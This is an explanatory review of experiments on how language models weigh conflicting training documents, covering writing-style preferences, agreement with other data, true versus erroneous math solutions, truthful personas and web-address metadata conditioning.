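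GPT-4 wrote 50 templates for each style, and each version of a person appeared in five of them. Llama 2 7B trained on the whole set five times, which gave it 25 exposures to each version. Both styles therefore had the same number of exposures and wordings.

Li and colleagues then compared the model's probabilities for two short, plain sentences, one for each version, such as "Olivia Hamilton was born at Nanjing" and the same sentence with "Paris". A preference score of 50 means that neither style's sentence is more probable overall. Small differences in probability can produce a high score. The table gives the scores for the style named first.

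| Comparison | Average | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Major | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
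| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| Social media over novels | 50.2 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 |

The model favoured both formal styles over both casual ones, and correct spelling over misspellings such as "hiyer edukashun". It had no overall preference between the two formal styles or between the two casual ones. Even in the most lopsided comparison, it favoured the novel's version for more than a third of the facts.

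Birth dates account for much of the effect. Without them, the average score for newspapers over social media would fall from 60.7 to 56.5. If each attribute had 1,000 test sentences, chance alone could move a score about three points either way, so the scores of 52.5 for employers and 48.1 for majors could not be distinguished from 50. The averages near 60 are too high for this sampling error to explain, but they are reported without any measure of how much results vary between training runs.

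Word order may also contribute to the scores. All the test sentences start with the person's name, and because of the reversal curse, a model learns little about a person from a sentence that gives the date before the name. If GPT-4's novel templates put the date first more often than its newspaper templates did, newspapers would have an advantage unrelated to formality.

### Checking the preference

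The plain test sentences might have favoured newspapers because they resembled newspaper writing. So Li and colleagues repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel, such as one saying that a person "was born under the bright sky of" a city. Newspapers (an average of 64.8) and scientific reports (64.2) still scored higher than novels.

They conclude that the style of the test sentence has no significant effect. That's true of the averages, but the scores for individual attributes changed a lot. In the comparison of newspapers with novels, the score for birth dates fell from 80.1 to 57.0, while the score for majors rose from 63.7 to 83.5. Each attribute had only one test sentence in each style, so the wording of a single sentence can apparently move a score by 20 points. The overall direction is therefore more reliable than any single score. The spelling comparison had no matching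 test with misspelled sentences, so the preference for well-spelled text could be partly due to its resemblance to the test sentences.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained on one style at a time and checked whether the model gave the true statement about a person a higher probability than three false ones. The model learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports than from the casual styles, and reached higher final accuracy. It also learned faster from well-spelled text. So formal text seems to have an advantage even when no other text contradicts it.

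When the training data described every person in ten styles, each with its own version of the facts, models learned best from textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia-style articles. This setup is closer to the web, where a model may train on many accounts of one subject.

The preference also appeared in other models, but its strength varied. Pythia-6.9B scored 77.3 for newspapers over social media, but only 53.3 for good over poor spelling. Two Chinese models, Baichuan-7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, scored 60.1 and 57.2 for newspapers with biographies translated into Chinese, and 58.8 each for good spelling. Of the three, Pythia had the strongest preference for newspapers and the weakest for good spelling, which suggests that the two preferences may not have the same cause.

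The preference for newspapers was stronger in larger Pythia models, as was implicit meta-learning with random tags. This trend, too, may not extend to current models, which are far larger.

### Agreement with the rest of the data

Li and colleagues propose that models favour newspapers because they learn which features of a text signal agreement with other training data, then use those features to select which of two conflicting facts to learn. Newspaper style would become such a feature if newspaper reports match other documents more often than novels do. This is close to Krasheninnikov and colleagues' account of reliable sources, but it applies to a whole style of writing rather than to one label.

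To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers. Each labelled biography began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from one group. Because the newspapers were invented, any preference between the groups had to come from the fine-tuning data.

Some people's biographies gave the model evidence about the newspapers. At a support ratio of 9:1, each of these people had one biography from a group A newspaper, one from a group B newspaper that contradicted it, and ten with no source, of which nine agreed with group A and one with group B. The preference score was calculated from the remaining people, who had only two biographies each, one from each group. No other document supported either biography, so the model could favour group A only because of what it had learned about the newspapers from other people's biographies.

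At a ratio of 5:5, the score was close to 50. It rose for all five attributes as the ratio became more uneven. In the 9:1 run, the preference grew gradually and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data.

Another version of the experiment used a single source, *Global News*, and separated the two groups by volume number, with one group below 1,000 and the other above. The model again came to prefer the group with more support. Li and colleagues conclude that models can base preferences on complex relations such as comparing numbers. However, numbers below 1,000 have at most three digits and those above have at least four, so the model could have relied on length alone. A dividing line at 500 would have been a better test.

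They also looked at the model's internal activations for four of the newspapers, two from each group. Activations for newspapers in the same group were close together when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography, but the groups did not separate when it came at the end. The first result fits the hypothesis. The second is hard to interpret because they averaged the activations over all the tokens, and the model processes text from left to right, so nearly all of those activations were computed before it reached a name at the end. The name could have little effect on the average, whatever the model had learned about it.

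### Erasing and reversing the preference for newspapers

The experiment with invented sources showed that agreement can create a preference. Li and colleagues then tried to change an existing one, using the same design but replacing the source names with newspaper and novel styles. Without supporting biographies, the model strongly preferred newspapers. With equal support for both styles, the score moved to about 50. With nine supporting biographies for the novel to every one for the newspaper, the model preferred novels.

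The reversal is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. The supporting biographies repeated the novels' facts in a neutral style, so they gave the model no extra practice with novels. The model still came to favour novels, even on people who had no supporting biographies.

The result with equal support is less clear, because those biographies also added a lot of neutral text, and the extra training alone might have weakened the old preference. A control run could add the same amount of neutral text about people who had no newspaper or novel biographies. If the preference for newspapers remained in that run, the equal support must have removed it in the original one.

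None of these results depends on truth, since the people don't exist and neither version of their lives is correct.

### Did pretraining create the preference in the same way?

The fine-tuning results show that a model can come to prefer a style because text in that style agrees with other text. But the original preference for newspapers arose in pretraining and could have had another cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal experiment on pretraining, because of the computation required, and that their findings may not carry over to real data.

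Formal text may simply be easier to predict. In an invented example, the facts in a biography contribute 40 units of loss in either style, while the other words contribute 20 in newspaper style and 60 in novel style. The facts account for two thirds of the loss in the newspaper version but two fifths in the novel version. Updates from the novel version's flowery phrases could interfere with learning the facts about the person. Misspellings could do the same, because a word such as "edukashun" breaks into several tokens that rarely occur together.

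A model may also have had more practice at learning biographical facts from formal text. News reports and encyclopaedias regularly give a real person's birth date, university and employer, and many of these details appear again in other texts, whereas the details of a novel's characters hardly ever appear outside the book. This practice could make a model better at linking names to details in newspaper prose, even if a newspaper and a novel that covered the same person were equally likely to agree with other texts.

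An experimenter could test the first explanation by measuring how well the model predicts each template before fine-tuning, then comparing formal and casual templates of equal difficulty and length. If the model still favored newspapers, ease of prediction couldn't be the whole reason. Testing the role of agreement in pretraining would require training two small models from random parameters, one on a collection where formal documents agree with most of the others and one on a collection where casual documents do. If the hypothesis is right, the second model should favor casual text.

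### Formal text in ordinary training data

Developers want to know what kind of text makes a model more capable. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on web text from a single register. A register is a kind of text tied to a situation, such as news, instructions or forum discussion. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens and tested it on nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

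Models trained on news did surprisingly badly, with an average accuracy of 41.8 per cent. Discussion forums gave 43.1 per cent, and opinion pieces, which include reviews and sermons, gave 44.7 per cent. A random sample of all registers gave 45.7 per cent, and the best combination, which mixed instructions, descriptions and opinion, gave 47.5 per cent. News did better on MMLU, a broad exam, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to its coverage of politics, business and science.

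This is consistent with models' preference for newspapers when biographies conflict. The benchmarks test whether a register contains what a model needs for nine tasks, many of which involve everyday reasoning. In the biographies, both styles contained the same kinds of facts in equal numbers. A model might favour a newspaper's version of a disputed fact and still become less capable if trained only on news.

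When text comes from real sources, the effects of formality can also be confused with those of content. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) further trained nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 30 million tokens of Québec French. The formal text came from literature, Wikipedia and news, and the informal text from forums, social media and transcribed speech. They then tested the models on matching regional expressions to their meanings. Formal text led to scores 5.3 points higher on average, and informal text made eight of the nine models worse than before the extra training.

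In CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.35 billion parameters, formal text raised the score from 27.5 to 35.7. To find out which sources mattered, Khan and colleagues removed them one at a time from the full mixture while keeping the amount of training the same. The score was 33.7 with the full mixture, 33.8 without Wikipedia, and 28.3 without literature. They conclude that the benefit came from the literature and not from formality itself, and suspect that older books contain more of the traditional expressions in the test.

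They also class literature as formal, whereas Li and colleagues treat novels as a casual style. These classifications don't really conflict, because a nineteenth-century novel has little in common with a GPT-4 biography that opens with "Once upon a time". But results about "formal text" may concern quite different documents from one study to the next.

A fairer comparison changes the wording but keeps the content. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages in shorter sentences and simpler words. They trained models with 28 to 500 million parameters from scratch on either the original or the simplified text. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, the two groups did about equally well. Without fine-tuning, models trained on the simplified text did better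 on grammar tests, while those trained on the original did better on tests of world knowledge and of tracking objects in a story.

The original text's advantage on world knowledge may come from details lost in the rewriting. In one example, the simplified version leaves out that the writer was sitting in an office. Only 79 per cent of the rewritten paragraphs scored at least 80 per cent on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Complex wording is also different from formal wording, since a newspaper can be formal and easy to read. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) also distinguishes how easy a text is to read from how well a small model learns from it.

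These studies offer little support for the idea that predictable text is always better to learn from. The simplified pages used a smaller, more predictable vocabulary but did not improve world knowledge. In the Québec experiment, removing literature gave the best perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token) on held-out Québec French, 10.46 instead of 15.91, but also the lowest score on regional expressions of any run that left out one source. Khan and colleagues think the held-out text had become easier, so the drop in perplexity doesn't show better learning. However, neither study compared equally informative documents that differed only in predictability, so ease of prediction could still explain the preference in the conflicting biographies.

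### Formality and confidence in the prompt

Formal wording can also make a model more likely to accept a claim in its prompt. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 3,462 false claims, such as London being the capital of France, in 19 forms. They analysed 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using only the facts that each model had answered correctly without the false claim.

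Models were more likely than average to go along with a claim in their prompt that London is the capital of France when it used formal language or appealed to an authority such as the *World Factbook*. They were less likely to when it expressed weak certainty, as in "might be London". But sentences addressed to a small child were also unusually persuasive, as were commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", so formality is only one of several things that affect how a model treats a claim.

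This differs from a preference in learning, because the false claim in the prompt competes with a fact the model has already learned. Size also had a different effect, since larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were less likely to follow the prompt, whereas the preference for newspapers in training grew with the size of the Pythia models.

The conflicting biographies could be adapted to test whether the confidence stated in training text affects what models learn. One version of each person's biography would use "definitely" and the other "might", and the model would see both equally often. The test sentences would need to contain neither word, since a model trained on "might have been born in Paris" could give "Paris" a higher probability after "might" than in a plain statement only because it had learned the phrase, and not because it had given the hedged claim less weight.

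## When documents contradict each other, does training favour the true one?

Mathematics is a better test than invented biographies of whether training favours the truth, because a program can check every answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026, and Krestnikov has since withdrawn several of its original claims because they did not hold up under a better measure.

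### Random and coherent errors

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, such as simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x, where the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as an answer of 2x + 11, which a model can't predict from the question. In another, the errors are coherent, meaning they follow the same false rule for every problem of a given type. For example, if the rule expands brackets as a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5. Outside mathematics, misprints and slips of memory are more like random errors, while a myth that many writers share is more like a coherent one.

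The main experiments used four GPT-2-style models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Later runs used models with up to 3.08 billion.

### How a model can pass the test without preferring the truth

Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. It works as a test for coherent errors, because each problem has only one wrong solution, but with random errors it is biased in favour of the truth.

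Suppose that half of the solutions in the training text are correct, and that an error can take 12 forms. A model that copies these frequencies and can't predict which error will appear gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of the 12 wrong answers about 0.04. The correct answer is 12 times as likely as any wrong one, so the model's pair accuracy is 100 per cent. Yet the model gives the wrong answers, taken together, as much probability as the correct one.

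Krestnikov's solution is to count all the wrong answers at once. The aggregate share is

P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

where the wrong answers include every one that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. For the model that copies frequencies, this comes to 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.0417), or 50 per cent. The neutral value stays at 50 per cent however many forms an error can take, as long as half of the training solutions are correct. The drawback is that an experimenter has to be able to list every possible wrong answer, which is rarely possible outside artificial data.

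The preference scores for newspapers and novels don't have this problem, because each style gave only one version of each fact.

### How much the models favour correct solutions

Krestnikov also used a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution but never both. The table shows the results for both corpora, in per cent.

| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors: pair accuracy | Main corpus, random errors: aggregate share | Second corpus, random errors: aggregate share | Second corpus, coherent errors: aggregate share |
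|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72 | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 84 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 89 | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 87 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

The largest model favours correct solutions over random errors, but much less than its pair accuracy of 87.4 per cent suggests. Its aggregate share is only 9 points above neutral. The smallest model on the second corpus, with a pair accuracy of 76.3 per cent and an aggregate share of 50.2 per cent, behaves almost exactly like the model that copies frequencies.

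On the main corpus, models below 86 million parameters show no sign of preferring true answers. A model that is bad at arithmetic spreads its probability over many answers, most of them wrong, so the very low shares for these models don't show that they prefer wrong answers. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with only correct solutions, which should give an aggregate share of 100 per cent. The 86-million-parameter model reached 99.7 per cent, but the smallest reached only 64.1 per cent. Poor arithmetic could therefore be hiding a weak preference for the truth in the small models.

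The aggregate share against coherent errors was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent on the main corpus, slightly below neutral. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to answer length. These models process text one character at a time, and every extra character lowers an answer's probability, so shorter answers tend to score higher. The false rule often gives shorter answers, as in the example above, where 2x + 5 has one character fewer than 2x + 15. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the share rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent, still slightly below neutral. On the second corpus it was almost exactly neutral in the two larger models.

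The training loss itself gives no reason to favour the truth in either case. With half of the solutions correct and 12 equally likely errors, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of q has an average loss of

−½ ln q − ½ ln[(1 − q)/12]

The prediction error on the training text is lowest, at 1.936, for a model that copies the frequencies (q = 0.5). It is slightly higher, at 1.952, for a model that favours the truth as much as the 86-million-parameter model does (q = 0.59). The preference probably comes from incomplete learning. Every correct solution supports the same general method, so a model can learn it from all the problems together, while random errors share no pattern it could learn. Krestnikov's experiments don't test this explanation directly.

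Even without a preference for the truth, a model can give more correct answers when the errors in its training data vary. Krestnikov had the models write out solutions, always choosing the most probable next character, and checked the answers with algebra software. The largest model solved 52.8 per cent of the problems after training on random errors and 35.5 per cent after training on coherent ones. The gap was at least 10 percentage points at every model size, including sizes at which the aggregate share showed no preference. When errors take many forms, each is improbable, so the correct answer can be the most probable one even if its probability is half or less.

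### Errors that a model can learn to predict

In the experiments so far, random errors could not be predicted from the question. Krestnikov also tested errors that look varied but follow a hidden pattern. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus a number from a ten-entry table, and the last digit of one of the numbers in the question determined which entry to add. For example, if the entry for 3 were 7, the wrong answer would be too large by 7 whenever the first number in the question ended in 3.

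Krestnikov ran this test on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and a more modern architecture, Qwen3, using only questions that were new to the models. The aggregate share was between 54.5 and 56.8 per cent with truly random errors, and within a point of neutral with one coherent rule. With the last-digit pattern, it fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 per cent, even though the calculation used the same list of possible wrong answers as for random errors.

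When the pattern depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6 and 49.2 per cent. When it depended on all the numbers in the question, none of the models learned it, and the share was above neutral again, at 53.2 to 56.1 per cent. These errors followed a fixed rule, but they were effectively random to the models. Whether an error is predictable therefore depends on the model, and a more capable one might learn these patterns.

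A share below 50 per cent probably doesn't mean that the models came to prefer the false system. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer predicted by the false pattern. A rough calculation from the two published shares gives the correct answer about 43 per cent of the probability, the predicted wrong answer about 24 per cent, and all the other wrong answers about a third. Neither the correct method nor the false pattern would produce those other answers, so much of the shortfall looks like confusion. Krestnikov says that the saved results can't show whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less confident in the correct one.

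The comparison has other weaknesses. The models trained on random and on predictable errors didn't see the same problems, the largest ones had only two training runs per condition, and training covered less than half of the available text. Architecture may matter too. With random errors, a GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters, close in size to the smallest Qwen3 model, had an aggregate share of 51.2 per cent, too close to neutral to show a preference. The GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters had a below-neutral share of 45.5 per cent in the same test, so the size at which a preference appears depends on the set-up.

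### The claims about compression

The paper's original hypothesis was that a model might favour whatever it can store most compactly, because its capacity is limited. The correct rules of algebra are compact and cover every problem, whereas a model would have to store random errors one by one. A single false rule is about as compact as the correct one, so the model would not favour the correct one. On this view, the longer the description a false system needs, the more strongly a model should favour the truth.

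Krestnikov ran two experiments to test this. In the first, a corpus contained up to ten false rules, and each problem used one chosen at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the smallest model's pair accuracy rose from 79.1 to 90.1 per cent, as the hypothesis predicted, but its aggregate share fell from 47.8 to 38.7 per cent. More rules meant more possible wrong answers to each problem, so each wrong answer was less probable and more likely to score below the correct one.

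In the second experiment, Krestnikov used a single false rule based on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent as the table grew. Its share against all possible wrong answers didn't rise, and was 51.3 per cent with the largest table. The models had not learned the larger tables well, so they couldn't predict which wrong answer the rule would give.

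Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of a false system's description. The revised paper also drops the claims that models give coherent errors disproportionate weight and that models of every size favour the truth over random errors. It now presents compression only as a possible explanation for the difference between random and coherent errors.

The second experiment also produced the one exception to the finding that models don't filter out coherent errors. When the table held only one number, the false rule was as simple as possible and each problem had just one wrong answer, yet the correct answer's share was above neutral at every model size, from 63.0 per cent at 12 million parameters to 55.6 per cent at 86 million. The right and wrong answers were almost equal in length, so length can't explain the advantage. Krestnikov leaves open which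 properties of a false rule determine whether a model resists it. The advantage was smaller in the larger models, so it might disappear with scale, but four small sizes are too few to tell.

### When false answers outnumber true ones

In most of these experiments, correct and wrong solutions were equally common. If a coherent false rule is more common than the correct one, the model favours the false rule. The smallest model favoured it in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of solutions used it, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. A pair counts however small the model's preference, so these results don't measure how much probability the model gave the false rule.

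Random errors influence a model less than their frequency would suggest, even when they are the majority. In another test, Krestnikov gave the 86-million-parameter model one correct solution and four different random errors for each problem. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct answer 20 per cent of the probability. This model gave it 36.1 per cent in aggregate, or 31.4 per cent for answers of equal length. The correct answer's gain over its training frequency was at least as large as with one error per problem, but the model still gave most of the probability to wrong answers.

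In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that a model can answer most questions correctly just by choosing the most common answer, even when most of its sources are wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts who described a fictional world. In one condition, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and held independently chosen false beliefs about the rest. After training on 100 such experts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were divided among many different mistakes.

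When the model instead picked answers at random in proportion to their probability, it was right only about as often as a single expert. This suggests that the model had mostly learned how often each answer appeared in its training data, and that the improvement came from how it chose its answer. *Transcendence* (2024) introduced this idea earlier and warned that the effect only removes errors and is no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

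The method fails if the experts share a mistake. If all 80 wrong experts believed the same thing, the most probable answer would be wrong every time. Abreu and colleagues accept that people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. In a second experiment, the experts wrote more about subjects they knew well. With enough experts and a strong tendency to stick to what they knew, the model could be highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small part of the facts, because the true answer was more common in the text even when most experts didn't know it. The model favours the answer found in most documents, so ten knowledgeable people who write a lot about a subject can outweigh a thousand who are wrong but seldom write about it.

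### False names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tested whether the results carry over from mathematics to ordinary text, by replacing names, places, dates and other details in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each detail had the same replacement everywhere, so that Paris, say, always became the same other city, while in the random version the replacements varied.

The models didn't favour the true paragraphs over the coherently altered ones. Pair accuracy was between 45.9 and 48.7 per cent across the four model sizes, where 50 per cent means no preference. With random replacements, it was around 70 per cent, but this isn't evidence that the models favoured the truth. A typical paragraph had eight altered details, each with many possible replacements, so a model that only copied frequencies would have a pair accuracy close to 100 per cent.

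The aggregate share wasn't informative here either, because even paragraphs with a single detail to replace had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. A model with 86 million parameters that had trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct version just 5.6 per cent of the total probability. For natural text, then, these experiments support only one half of the result, that models don't filter out consistent falsehoods.

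Myths differ from mathematics in one way: a false belief usually conflicts with other things people know. Krestnikov explored this by adding steps that checked an answer using another kind of problem. These checks raised pair accuracy against coherent errors from 47.2 to 70.9 per cent in the smallest model, and from 51.4 to 60.5 per cent in the largest. Models may therefore favour a false rule less when it leads to visible contradictions elsewhere, but Krestnikov didn't measure the aggregate share for this test, so the gain could be another artefact of pair accuracy.

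### Learning which writers are truthful

The mathematics problems contained no clues about who wrote them, but text on the web can. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that models use such clues to learn to separate truth from falsehood. Truthful writers may have things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If so, a model can group them into one type of writer, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. When a new text fits that persona, the model can predict that its other statements are true.

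The researchers tested this with a small four-layer model trained from scratch on arithmetic by invented writers. Each of the four operation symbols had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, two writers used the true meaning of all four symbols most of the time, and a third mostly used the false meanings. In the other version, each writer was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap between them, so the data contained no consistently truthful type of writer.

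The training data also included equations by four more writers, but only with the first three symbols. Joshi and colleagues then had the model complete equations by these writers that used the fourth symbol. When trained on the first version of the data, the model used the true meaning for the most truthful writer and the false meaning for the least truthful. With the second version, its completions did not follow this pattern, and it used the false meaning even for the most truthful writer. It had apparently matched that writer with another who was truthful about two of the same symbols but used the false meaning of the fourth.

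The experiment shows that a model can generalise from a writer's record to statements it has never seen that writer make. In the similar source-tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the tag changed how much the model learned from new documents, whereas here the model learned which answer goes with which writer. The model also retained the false meanings. Joshi and colleagues trained linear probes to read both possible answers from the model's activations. Whichever writer the equation belonged to, the probes found the true answer in at least 91 per cent of cases and the false one in at least 79 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model works out both answers and then picks the one that fits the writer.

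Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a real language model is less clear. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant model, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Human judges rated 31.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions from the same test as truthful before the fine-tuning and 58.0 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't have this effect. The researchers argue that the model can't have learned the new answers from the training questions, so it must have switched to a truthful persona it already had.

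However, many questions in TruthfulQA contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have learned to contradict the question. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54.2 to 59.4 per cent, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the figure to 30.7 per cent. So it seems easier to make a model untruthful in general than truthful.

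Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a version of this account that doesn't depend on style. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that notices one false claim can then predict more accurately that the next will be false too. Their simplest training example consists of two facts in a row, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reading saves a model

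−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second fact. This comes to one bit if half of the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. Even so, a small model learned to make the distinction when 99 per cent were correct. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but its activations began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500.

In this experiment, "true" means the most frequent answer for a given subject, so a popular myth would count as true. The model also uses the distinction to predict falsehoods better, which is different from favouring the truth. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones.

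A test of whether falsehoods cluster used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as true or false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a meeting and a press conference did not take place would contain two "false" events. So the figures are weak evidence that false claims cluster on the web, and the whole account depends on that assumption.

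### What happens to the losing version

Even when a model favours one of two conflicting facts, it may keep the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as their university. The researchers compared these models with versions trained on only one biography per person.

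In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions of the model became steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. After that, the version with conflicting information became less certain, while the other kept growing more certain. The other three models showed the same pattern. Copying activations from another prompt into a single late layer made Llama 3.2 1B switch from one university to the other in up to 73 per cent of cases, but GPT-2 XL switched in only about 24 per cent. The intervention worked less well on real facts that have changed or that people dispute. Pham and colleagues suggest that the models may store the competing facts separately, which fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that both answers remain available.

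A model can therefore still repeat a falsehood under a different prompt, even when training favoured the true version. Longer training doesn't reliably solve this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in pretraining on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The prompt contained examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, so a model could judge new claims by whether they were true or by whether they sounded true. Models switched back and forth between the two as training went on, instead of steadily getting better at recognising the truth.

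Developers who remove duplicates or mix many sources can expect some protection against scattered mistakes, which contradict each other as well as the truth, but less against a falsehood that many pages repeat in the same form. Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors would get past filters that rely on diversity. Training weakly filters out unpredictable errors, but the evidence gives no reason to think that it filters out claims because they are false. These experiments all used models much smaller than current ones, and the clearest results come from mathematics, so they can't show how strong the effect is in practice. They also provide little evidence about falsehoods that someone plants on purpose, especially if the text comes with a warning that it is false.

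## Does attaching web addresses to pretraining text help a model learn?

Developers usually discard a page's web address before training, although it shows where the text comes from and is easy to keep. Attaching the address to the text is an example of metadata conditioning, which means pretraining a model on documents labeled with information about them. Allen-Zhu and Li predicted that adding domain names would help models store more knowledge, as their special token did.

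### Training with addresses, then without

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on ordinary web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, has two stages. In the first, which covers 90 per cent of training, each document follows a line with its domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model can use the address to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the address itself.

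For the last 10 per cent of training, MeCo uses documents without addresses so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters that was trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 per cent on ten tests that did not supply an address. A model trained without addresses averaged 55.7 per cent, and one trained with MeCo averaged 56.7 per cent.

A model trained with MeCo, which attaches web addresses to pretraining text, scored 56.7 per cent after 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion to reach the same score, so MeCo needed a third less data. MeCo raised the score by 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and by 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion, though the largest trained on only 80 billion tokens.

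The average also rose on two other collections of web text, so the gain is probably real, but two of the ten tests account for 85 per cent of it in the main comparison. One is OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the score rose from 46.0 to 51.2. The standard model had scored 50.2 on that test much earlier in training, but its score later fell. The other is TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The score on MMLU, the broad exam, rose by only 0.2 points.

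Gao and colleagues trained one model per condition. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeated the last tenth of the standard run with different data, and the average hardly changed. That doesn't show how much a completely new run would differ.

MeCo also did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text. Without an address, the model's perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model. MeCo's benefit is therefore modest compared with that of Allen-Zhu and Li's token, though the two results are hard to compare directly because general tests don't measure how many facts a model has stored.

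### Choosing an address at the time of use

A user can influence the answers of a model trained with MeCo by putting a web address before the question. Gao and colleagues tried the addresses of two real websites, the trivia site factmonster.com and the anonymous forum boards.4chan.org. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 per cent with the trivia site's address, 53.6 with the forum's and 54.7 with no address.

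A web address added to a prompt can help even if it doesn't exist. The researchers chose a suitable address for each of the ten tests, and most were invented, such as factquizmaster.com. These addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent, but the standard model's only from 55.7 to 55.8. When the models generated text freely, starting with Wikipedia's address also reduced toxic language in both, with a larger reduction for MeCo.

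Changing the address in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to give the better answers. This fits Joshi and colleagues' account of truthful personas. But the improvement is weak evidence that the model has learned that one site is more accurate than another. Trivia sites are full of short questions and correct answers, so their addresses may just prompt the model to use the right format. Comparing an accurate quiz site with one that is often wrong would separate the effect of accuracy from that of format.

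### Scrambled addresses

Gao and colleagues tested whether the words in an address matter during training by replacing every domain name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was again 56.7 per cent. They conclude that the label mainly serves to group documents by source. Topic labels written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well, at 56.6 per cent.

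The test with random strings rules out the explanation that the model benefits from understanding words like "wikipedia", but the model could still be learning which sources are reliable. A scrambled address appears on all of a site's pages, so a model could learn how reliable the site is just as well from "7dsjuj3a-olp0" as from its real name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' source tags were also random strings, and models still came to internalise more from text with one tag than from text with the other.

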